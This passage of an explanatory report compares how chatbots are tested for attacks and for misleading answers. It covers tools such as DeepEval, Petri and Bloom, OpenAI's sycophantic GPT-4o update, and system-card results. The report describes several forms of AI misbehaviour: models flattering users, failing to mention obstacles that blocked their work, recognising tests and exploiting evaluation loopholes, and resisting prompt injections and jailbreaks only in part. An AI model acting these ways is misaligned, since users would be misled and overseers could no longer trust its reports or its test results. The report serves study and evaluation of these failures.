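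Vendors also sell monitoring for chatbots in live use, partly to find problems that testers didn't foresee. Confident AI, which develops DeepEval, advertises software that groups failed conversations by type and tracks customers' sentiment. This software might find chatbots that annoy people, but the bank's customer wasn't annoyed. She thought she had found a good account, and she would discover the mistake only when she took her money out.

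### Failures outside the document

TruLens' *RAG Triad* combines context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance, and says that good results on all three give "confidence that our LLM app is free from hallucination". This holds if hallucination means only content that the model made up, and not falsehoods that come from the source, such as the bank's outdated 5% rate.

When a document is out of date, a groundedness metric can even mark down a correct answer. Suppose the chatbot also has access to the bank's website, finds the new rate of 4% there and tells the customer. If the judge has only the old document, the reply loses marks for contradicting it. Manning's chapter lists detecting and rejecting incorrect or conflicting passages among the qualities of a robust RAG system, but a metric can't measure that ability unless it compares replies with a source independent of those passages.

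DeepEval does offer one test that doesn't depend on the deployer's documents, TruthfulQA, which is a public set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. This ready-made test for false beliefs is useful when a company is choosing between models, but it has no questions about the bank's account.

The groundedness calculation loses framing at its first step, when the judge splits the answer into claims. The slanted wording "just $8,900" from the JANUS experiment becomes the claim that the maximum is $8,900, which the source supports. The order of the facts is lost too, so the score is the same whether the attractive rate came first or last. A tester could write a rubric about slanted wording, but none of DeepEval's ready-made metrics is about framing.

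The tools also handle confidence crudely. The bank's document doesn't forecast interest rates, so the Ragas rule counts both "Interest rates will certainly not fall this year" and "Interest rates may fall this year" as unsupported. The two get the same score, although only the first is overconfident. DeepEval advertises "calibrated probabilities", but these describe the confidence of the judge, Jev, in its verdict, not whether the chatbot's own confidence is justified.

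A groundedness metric might catch some sycophancy, since a reply like "You're right, it's ideal" makes a claim that the document doesn't support. But the metric scores one reply at a time, and one reply is often not enough to reveal sycophancy. DeepEval, a leading quality tool, lists no metric for sycophancy, whereas Giskard, a red-teaming vendor, has a ready-made probe for it.

DeepEval's "Non-Advice" safety metric could work against the customer. Databricks describes it as checking whether a model "inappropriately" gives advice in restricted domains, and banks have good reasons to stop a chatbot from recommending investments. The misleading reply would pass because it only lists features. A reply warning the customer not to choose this account for six months' saving is closer to financial advice, and a strict judge might fail it.

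### One vendor with two kinds of report

Confident AI develops both DeepEval and DeepTeam, and it has twice changed how it separates quality testing from red teaming. Red teaming began as a feature of DeepEval. The *Introduction* to that early version distinguished it from "standard LLM evaluation" because it simulates a malicious user. With DeepEval 3.0, the company moved all red teaming into DeepTeam, which it described as a separate project for security. The current DeepEval package again includes a red-teaming module, as a trial version. DeepEval's *Red Teaming Quickstart* says the module works with the models, test cases and commands that people already use for quality testing.

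This history is evidence against a technical explanation for the split, since the same judges can score both kinds of test and the same package can contain them. The tests still differ in who uses the results and what the tester has to provide.

| | Quality evaluation | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question, as Strands Agents puts it | "How well did the agent do?" | "Can an attacker make it misbehave?" |
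| What the tester provides | Questions, retrieved passages, sometimes reference answers | Access to the chatbot |
| Whom Confident AI has in mind | Engineers, quality-assurance staff, subject experts, product managers | Security teams, compliance officers, product managers, engineers |
| Result | Scores from 0 to 1, with reasons | Pass rates for each vulnerability, severity scores, compliance reports |

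Answer-quality testing and red teaming both have features for product managers and engineers, but only red teaming has features for security and compliance staff. Confident AI's *Introduction to AI Red Teaming* promises severity ratings on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software, and reports that follow the EU AI Act and the OWASP and NIST lists. The company's sales material also mentions audit logs and dashboards "so you can prove compliance". Results go into what Confident AI's *Red Team Using DeepEval* calls a Risk Profile, which the company includes only in its enterprise plan.

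Red teaming is also easier to start. DeepEval's module generates its attacks during the test, so the tester doesn't have to prepare any questions. DeepTeam doesn't even need a description of the system, on the reasoning that malicious users won't have one either. Confident AI's hosted service needs only a connection to the chatbot. To calculate groundedness, a tester needs the passages that the chatbot retrieved for each reply, which usually means access to its inner workings. An outside auditor could therefore run an attack test on the bank's chatbot fairly easily, but would need the bank's help to check the chatbot's answers against the bank's documents. DeepEval can save some work by generating artificial test questions, but the tester still needs the passages.

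The separation matters in practice when a chatbot makes a false statement. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives someone three correct facts but falsely says that the account opens at 7%. DeepEval's red-teaming module has a "misinformation" vulnerability that covers factual errors and unsupported claims. If a red-team test produces this reply and the judge detects the error, the reply scores 0, lowers the pass rate for misinformation and can appear in the Risk Profile.

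In a quality test, the same reply gets a faithfulness score of 0.75 because three of its four claims are truthful. That is above DeepEval's default pass mark, so the reply passes. Even a failing score wouldn't count as a vulnerability. DeepEval's guidance treats low faithfulness as a problem with the prompt or the model, for engineers to fix. A company can block a release over a low quality score, an option Confident AI sells to large customers, but someone has to decide which score is too low.

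## Do AI developers test for misleading answers before release?

The bank rents its model from a developer, and developers test for some kinds of misleading answers. The large ones publish results on hallucination, and some also cover sycophancy or whether a model reports its own work honestly. But they use their own questions and instructions, which differ from the bank's. Some of the tests are also recent, and OpenAI, for example, had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025.

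### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April, hoping to make the model's personality more intuitive. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

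In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback from users. On 2 May, it published a second explanation that described the training. To tune a model, OpenAI has it write replies, rates them using several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as better use of memory, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the causes.

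The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
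| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small group of real users | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the launch process | None |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. None of that work had become part of the launch process.

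The A/B test gave the new version to a few users and compared their reactions with other people's. This catches changes that annoy people, but someone who has just heard that her plan is excellent isn't annoyed, so a sycophantic model can do well in the test because it is sycophantic. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* suggests that choosing updates this way will gradually favour models that keep people coming back. The bank would have the same problem with customer ratings.

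OpenAI chose to trust the good scores over the doubts of a few testers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this the biggest miss in a note posted the same day as the second account (Willison, 2025).

The safety row in the table is the most relevant to why testing concentrates on attacks. The OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. So a leading developer had the same division between attacks and misleading answers as the market for testing tools.

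Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could measure them only roughly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, listed less sycophancy among the new model's main advances. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. OpenAI had gone from a public failure to a published measurement in about three months, which suggests that sycophancy had gone untested before launch mainly because nobody had required the test. The scores don't show, however, how well the test detects subtler flattery. US state attorneys general have since asked AI companies to test for sycophancy too.

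### What system cards report

In a *system card* or *model card*, a developer describes a new model and how it was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how elaborate attack testing has become. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reported how often the model refused to give unsafe help, with margins of error. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks. In a second test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series.

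The card also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt-injection attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. It withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override instructions from the developer or operator. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum.

The same card covers false answers more briefly than attacks. According to its table of contents, the chapter on attacks takes up about four pages and the one on hallucinations about one. Two more pages cover deceptive interactions with users, in coding and when a search tool is broken. The chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy or calibration. Page counts are a rough measure, though. The alignment chapter, at more than 20 pages, is much longer than the one on attacks, and it deals largely with whether the model respects restrictions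 and behaves properly when it works on its own.

The only subsection on hallucinations is titled "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Such cases have the advantage of coming from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice. The collection would probably include invented citations but not the bank's reply.

The health chapter comes closer to testing for omissions. It includes HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025 that scores replies to medical questions against criteria doctors wrote for each conversation. Some criteria cover what a complete answer has to mention. The bank could write a similar rubric for its savings account, though for HealthBench, OpenAI paid for the medical expertise.

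Other developers report a different mix of tests. The table compares OpenAI's card with Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 3 Pro. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind cards are from November 2025, so they are a weaker guide to what those companies test today.

| Property | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
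|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Cases flagged by users | Factual questions and questions with false premises | Two factual-accuracy benchmarks |
| Sycophancy | No heading | Scores from automated audits | No score |
| Honesty about work done | Coding and broken-search tests | Covered in the alignment assessment | No score |
| Calibration | No heading | Only indirectly, by counting when the model declines to answer | No score |
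| Attacks and forbidden content | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, unsafe requests | Prompt injection, harmful requests | Breaches of content policy |

All three companies test for hallucination, which makes it the best-covered epistemic property. Google DeepMind reported its accuracy results alongside mathematics and coding as measures of the model's capabilities, separately from its safety results. A company can therefore measure whether answers are true without treating false ones as a safety problem.

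xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) instead puts sycophancy and overconfidence under "Loss of Control Risk". xAI ran an automated audit for harmful tendencies, which it divides into those that could be catastrophic, such as deception and sabotage, and those that could not, such as sycophancy and overconfidence. Overconfidence is one side of poor calibration, so xAI at least looks for a property that has no heading in OpenAI's card.

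The difference in coverage between OpenAI and Anthropic is not new. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, regards OpenAI's as light reading. He wrote in *GPT-5.6* that they lack many things an Anthropic card includes.

### GPT-6.2 and unmentioned obstacles

Developers now also look for one kind of omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

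Suppose someone at the bank asks the model to add up last month's complaints from twelve branches, but one branch's file is missing. The model replies with a total and doesn't mention that it covers only eleven. The arithmetic may be correct, but the reader now wrongly believes the total covers the whole bank. This failure resembles Wednesday's reply but is easier to test for, because a tester who removes the file knows what an honest report must mention.

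On most alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes the card, reports that they resisted jailbreaks less well at first and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce how often obstacles go unmentioned. It thus measured, published and acted on both an attack failure and an honesty failure in the same release, a clear change from April 2025.

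But the second remedy applies only to Codex. A bank that builds its own assistant on GPT-6.2 would have to write similar instructions and check that they work with its own files. It would also need to know about the problem, so the system card is useful even to a deployer whose chatbot does quite different work.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic open-sourced two of its testing tools, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom in December 2025. They are the strongest evidence that tests for sycophancy and deception can be packaged and shared the same way as tests for attacks.

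Petri has the same basic parts as an automated red-teaming tool. A test works like this:

1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, along with what to look for.
2. A language model called the auditor turns the description into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and invents any tools or documents the target asks for.
3. The auditor talks to the target over many turns. If a line of conversation leads nowhere, it can go back and try another.
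4. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours.

That list includes sycophancy, deceiving the user, encouraging a user's delusions, seeking power and cooperating with harmful requests. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 of these scenario descriptions on 14 models from several developers. The scenarios are written in ordinary language, so adding one takes no programming, although setting up the tool does. Petri runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, which CSET placed at the do-it-yourself end of its scale.

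Researchers use Petri to explore what a model does in a given situation and score many behaviours at once. Bloom instead measures how often a single behaviour appears across many situations. It interprets the researcher's description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, runs them, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7, which is closely equivalent to an attack success rate.

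Anthropic published Bloom results on 16 models for four behaviours: "delusional sycophancy", sabotage under instruction, self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself. To check how well models could judge the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers labelled 40 by hand. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. The agreement is good, but the sample was small and these behaviours tend to be obvious when they occur. A misleading order of facts may be harder for a judge model to recognise.

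The known users of these tools are mostly researchers. Anthropic uses automated audits of this kind for its system cards, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Trainees in AI safety research programmes were also early users. Researchers' use of the tools doesn't show that banks or retailers want them.

Neither tool came with a ready-made test for missing conditions, but a deployer could adapt either one. The bank could reword its rubric as a behaviour for Bloom to look for. Bloom would then generate customers with different sums, deadlines and plans, including some who need their money back within a year. This would go beyond the rubric in a quality tool, which scores only the questions that somebody has already collected. But Bloom would also invent the bank's instructions and account terms unless the bank supplied the real ones.

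### From pre-release tests to real customers

Even a developer that tested for all six failures would be testing under conditions that differ from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now distinguish more often between a test and real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Honesty tests are affected too, because a model that is more careful when it recognises a test will score better than its everyday behaviour warrants.

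GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz expects the trend to continue unless OpenAI changes its approach. OpenAI cautioned alongside its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Developers try to make their tests more realistic by basing them on actual use. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, OpenAI used the distribution of conversations with an earlier model to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

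This approach works because OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT and how its own employees use Codex. OpenAI can't reproduce the bank's chatbot without the bank's instructions, documents and conversations, each of which can cause a misleading answer from a model that did well in tests before release. The slanted summaries in the JANUS experiment came from the instructions, and the outdated 5% rate came from the bank's document. The customer's six months matter only because this account has a withdrawal charge, which no developer's general test would include.

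Developers' test results are still useful to the bank, which can compare published scores and start with a model that rarely flatters people or invents facts. Developers' tests can also reveal general habits, such as failing to mention obstacles, that the bank would struggle to find with a few hundred questions of its own.

But developers' testing can't explain why deployers have so few tools for finding misleading answers, because developers test even more thoroughly for attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra withstands nearly all the prompt injections in its tests, yet vendors still sell deployers dozens of tests for prompt injection. Those tests are worth running because a finished product has instructions, documents and tools that the developer never saw, which is an equally good reason to test for misleading answers.

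## How much harm do misleading answers do, compared with attacks?

The simplest defence of today's testing tools is that attacks do more damage than misleading answers, but this is hard to check because most published figures count failures, not the harm they cause. Misleading answers are probably much more common, while a successful attack can do far more harm than one misleading answer.

### How often ordinary answers mislead

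In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports the results. The organisers took the questions from what audiences search for and did not try to trick the assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written them.

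They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. That figure probably overstates how often a reader would form a false belief, because the most common problem, in 31% of replies, was sourcing, and a reply that links to the wrong article may still be true. About 20% of replies had significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead the reader. In 14%, the reply lacked context that a non-expert would need, which is the closest match to the problem with the bank's Wednesday reply.

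One of the errors resembles the bank's outdated interest rate. When a BBC journalist asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, because AI assistants use their work and may draw readers away from them. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' articles where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The assistants also improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but that figure describes models that developers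 have since replaced.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several newer studies. One of them, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states. It compared their replies with reference answers compiled from official sources. Of the 900 replies in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong, including two that gave the wrong date for Election Day. The share of accurate and complete replies ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all six models, it was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

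*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger project by the US group Innovating for the Public Good, which took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. A third study, by Forum AI, covered general news as well as elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives its main results.

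| Study | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting, in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step | 5.9% |
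| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

The rates vary because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things. Some also chose difficult cases. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date. They also collected only one reply to each question. Still, even at the lowest rate in the table, about one reply in 17 could cause a voter practical trouble.

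Omissions are harder to classify. De la Fuente and colleagues describe the 12% of replies that were outdated or wrong as the ones that could seriously mislead a voter. Under their scoring rules, however, an incomplete reply is correct at its core but leaves out a required step, which could lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. The incomplete replies, another 16%, could therefore also cause people to lose their votes. The bank's reply was incomplete in the same way.

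Omissions may also persist after developers have fixed plain errors. States United's *AI and Elections* found that technically accurate replies to voters were often incomplete, even where the error rate had fallen to 0%. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, apparently in the same tests.

### Honest questions and loaded ones

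De la Fuente and colleagues also tested the same six models with leading questions built on false or disputed claims, for example about voting machines or non-citizens voting. In English, no model agreed with the claims more than 4% of the time. So the models did better with users pushing a falsehood than with users asking how to vote.

The comparison is rough because a model could pass a loaded question by rejecting the claim, whereas an ordinary question required a complete answer. Two of the models also hedged on about a fifth of the loaded questions. A loaded question is also a much weaker attack than a jailbreak or a prompt injection. But garak's "misleading" module works similarly to the loaded questions, so these results suggest that a model could do well on it and still give many voters incomplete instructions.

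The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found the same strength when they questioned chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, which matters because far more people see them. De la Fuente and colleagues cite figures showing that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots and 60% read AI summaries of search results.

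### What companies report

Business surveys offer a more direct comparison between inaccuracy and security problems. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* draws on a survey of 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations, which the consulting firm carried out in June and July 2025. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, a news story about the results, 51% of respondents reported at least one negative consequence from using AI:

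| Negative consequence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 30% |
| Cybersecurity problems | 10% |
| Breaches of regulations or similar compliance problems | 8% |

Three times as many respondents therefore reported inaccuracy as reported security problems. This is good evidence that companies encounter inaccuracy more often, but it doesn't show which problem did more harm, because inaccuracy includes both a wrong figure that an employee spots in a draft report and a wrong dosage that reaches a patient. The survey also covers AI in general, so some of the inaccuracy probably comes from systems other than chatbots.

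Security teams have trouble with inaccurate AI as well. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) summarizes research by the SANS Institute, a security training company. In that research, 63% of security practitioners found significant shortcomings in AI used to detect and respond to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. The share who actively used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so wider use may explain part of the increase. A security team that trusts a wrong answer from its own AI may miss a real attack, so misleading answers and attacks are harder to separate than the design of testing tools implies.

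### From a wrong answer to a misled reader

A wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody believes it. The field studies tested replies but did not follow the people who might rely on them. Surveys suggest that many readers would believe a wrong answer. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, only 24% said they find it easy to tell what is true.

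The assistants rarely gave readers a reason to doubt them, declining to answer only 0.5% of the questions in the broadcasters' study, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Some replies could have talked people out of true beliefs. When journalists asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

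Bengio and colleagues also report that, in experiments, text written by AI can influence people as effectively as text written by humans. But an experiment on persuasion can't show how many bank customers would check the terms before opening an account. Some would, and they would lose a few minutes to the misleading reply. Others might phone the bank or ask a second chatbot.

The effects may also build up slowly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that poorly aligned AI systems could weaken the thinking skills of people who use them to acquire knowledge. The paper cites early research on how these models affect political beliefs and cognitive abilities, but its argument is mostly about future systems, and it doesn't estimate the size of the harm. If the argument is right, much of the damage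 would never appear in a list of incidents, because no single answer would have caused it.

### The case for testing attacks first

Customers ask what they need to know and usually accept the first reply, so if 1% of replies are bad, about 1% of customers get a bad one. But an attacker can keep trying until an attack works and then reuse it, so the average failure rate doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed.

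This makes even the 0.21% of hidden prompt injections that got past GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests important. If each attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.9979ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% |
| 100 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their odds of success, but a bank can also block somebody who has tried 50 times. Even so, a failure rate that would be excellent for honest customers can be dangerous with a persistent attacker.

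Attackers also choose their targets. A chatbot's error may affect a customer with 100 in savings or one with 100,000, but a thief will look for the larger account. If the bank lets an AI agent make transfers, a successful prompt injection could move money before anyone reads the output. One leak can also expose the records of thousands of customers who never used the chatbot.

Misleading answers can also reach many people. The bank's chatbot can give the same incomplete reply to everyone who asks about savings, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in a product with 500 million weekly users. An agent with access to accounts can cause losses without an attacker, for example by misreading the terms and moving a customer's money into the wrong account. Scale and access to accounts therefore make both kinds of failure worse. The main difference is that an attacker can search for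 the most damaging failure and cause it on purpose.

Evidence of actual losses is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They also describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. In these cases, attackers mostly use AI as a tool rather than target it. Testing the bank's chatbot for data leakage wouldn't stop a criminal from writing scam emails with a different model. McKinsey's 10% for cybersecurity doesn't isolate attacks on AI systems either, so neither source shows how much companies have lost to attacks on their chatbots.

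### How the two kinds of harm might add up

The comparison depends on the numbers, as an invented calculation shows. The bank's customer ended up 50 worse off than if she had left her money alone. If every customer misled in this way loses the same amount, we can compare their total loss with the average yearly cost of a breach, which is the cost of one breach multiplied by the chance of one in a given year.

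| Cost of one breach | Chance of a breach each year | Average yearly cost | Misled customers a year who would lose the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 million | 1% | 500,000 | 10,000 |

A large bank could plausibly mislead 200 customers a year about a popular account. Misleading 10,000 in exactly this way is less likely, so in the last row the breach would probably do more harm. The harm also depends on the subject. Wrong advice about a mortgage could cost one customer thousands, and wrong medical advice could kill someone.

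Averages also leave out the risk that a single large loss will be ruinous. A breach that costs 50 million could ruin a small bank, while 10,000 customers can survive a combined loss of 500,000, an average of 50 each. The bank may therefore sensibly spend more on preventing the breach than its average cost would justify, but the risk to the bank doesn't make the customers' losses any smaller.

### Why the counts mislead

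The bank would find it hard to fill in that table with real numbers, because misleading answers are less likely to be noticed and reported than attacks. Many countries require companies to report breaches of personal data, and a customer whose money disappears will usually complain. But a customer who gets a poor return because of a misleading answer may blame interest rates or herself. Databases of AI incidents also undercount misleading answers, because a case enters them only after somebody has noticed it and connected it to an AI system.

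Surveys, by contrast, may overstate the harm from misleading answers relative to attacks. Employees who use AI every day can easily recall a mistake when McKinsey asks, even one they corrected within seconds. A competent thief tries to leave no trace, so some companies that reported no security problem may have had one.

Companies that monitor AI more closely also find more errors, so a company with no recorded errors may not be looking for them. Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, told IT Brief UK that the companies getting the most from AI tend to report more negative consequences than others. He said this is because they are more ambitious and probably use AI in critical work that needs sensitive monitoring.

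Successful attacks may also be rare partly because companies test for them. If red teaming prevents attacks, a low count is no reason to do less of it. The same reasoning applies to invented facts, which developers have worked on for years, but much less to omissions, because so few tools test for them.

### Can severity explain the tools?

In many products, the worst attacks probably do more harm than the worst misleading answers, especially when an AI agent can spend money or open private files. That justifies testing those products for attacks first. Some of the tools' tests are also consistent with this focus on the worst harm. For instance, Promptfoo's plugins for wrong dosages and poor medical triage cover the areas where a false answer can do the most damage.

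But the menus don't closely match how severe the failures are. Promptfoo has a general plugin that tests for endorsing a competitor, which is embarrassing but rarely ruinous, and none that tests for leaving out a cost the customer will have to pay. If vendors ranked failures by the harm they do to people, they would put the omission well above the endorsement.

Severity also can't explain why a company would test only for attacks. The first few tests for data leakage may prevent a disaster, but the fortieth will usually find less than the third. At some point, a first test for missing conditions becomes more useful than another test for leaks, even if leaks are far more serious.

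The ranking of the two risks should also vary by product. A chatbot that answers only from public documents, with no access to accounts or customer records, has little for an attacker to steal. Customers still make decisions based on its answers, so misleading ones may well be its most serious risk.

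## Is a misleading answer harder to measure than a successful attack?

Tests for misleading answers differ from attack tests more in preparation than in scoring. A vendor can run the same attack on any company's chatbot, but a test for misleading answers usually needs facts about the product and the people who use it. Ease of scoring may also affect which tests vendors offer, since they can only sell tests they can score, and it is easier to check whether a reply contains an account number than whether it gives the reader a false impression. But many attack scores are less reliable than they look, and researchers already have several workable ways to measure misleading answers.

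### The appeal of attack success rate

If a tool makes 1,000 attempts and the judge marks 30 of them as successful, the attack success rate is 3%. In general, for *N* attempts:

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) ÷ N

Each J is 1 if the judge marks that attempt as successful and 0 if it doesn't, so the verdicts are easy to average. The judge needs little knowledge of the world because it only has to decide whether the model gave away a secret or did something forbidden. The average gives each release a single number, so a manager can see that the rate fell from 3% in October to 2% in November.

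The formula adds up a judge's verdicts, though, which may differ from what really happened. It also leaves open what counts as one attempt.

### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They compare the first condition to a medical trial, where a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug than three-year survival rate on the old one would not show that the new drug is better.

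Studies of jailbreaks make a similar mistake when they allow one method more tries than another. Suppose a forbidden request has a 1% chance of success each time, independently of the other tries, and a tester counts the request as a success if any try works:

| Tries per request | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The model is equally safe in every row. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method collected 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method got only one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with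 a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

The requests themselves can also be a problem, because a model looks unsafe if it answers harmless ones that the test treats as forbidden. Those 160 were supposed to break the big AI companies' rules, yet in the earlier study models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One is about how creators of adult content manage their online presence, which is hardly a forbidden topic. Of ten requests about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

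Errors by the judge can even make two equally safe systems look different. If *α* is the true success rate, then on average:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × *α*) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − *α*))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks really succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

| | System A | System B |
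|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A customer comparing the two reports would choose System A for no good reason. Something similar happened with real models in a study the paper cites. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model seemed safer.

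These criticisms apply to comparing rates. Red teaming can also prove that a failure can happen. A single leaked customer record is reason enough for the bank to start fixing the leak, whatever the rate, but a single misleading reply is just as good a reason to fix the chatbot.

### How accurate the tools' judges are

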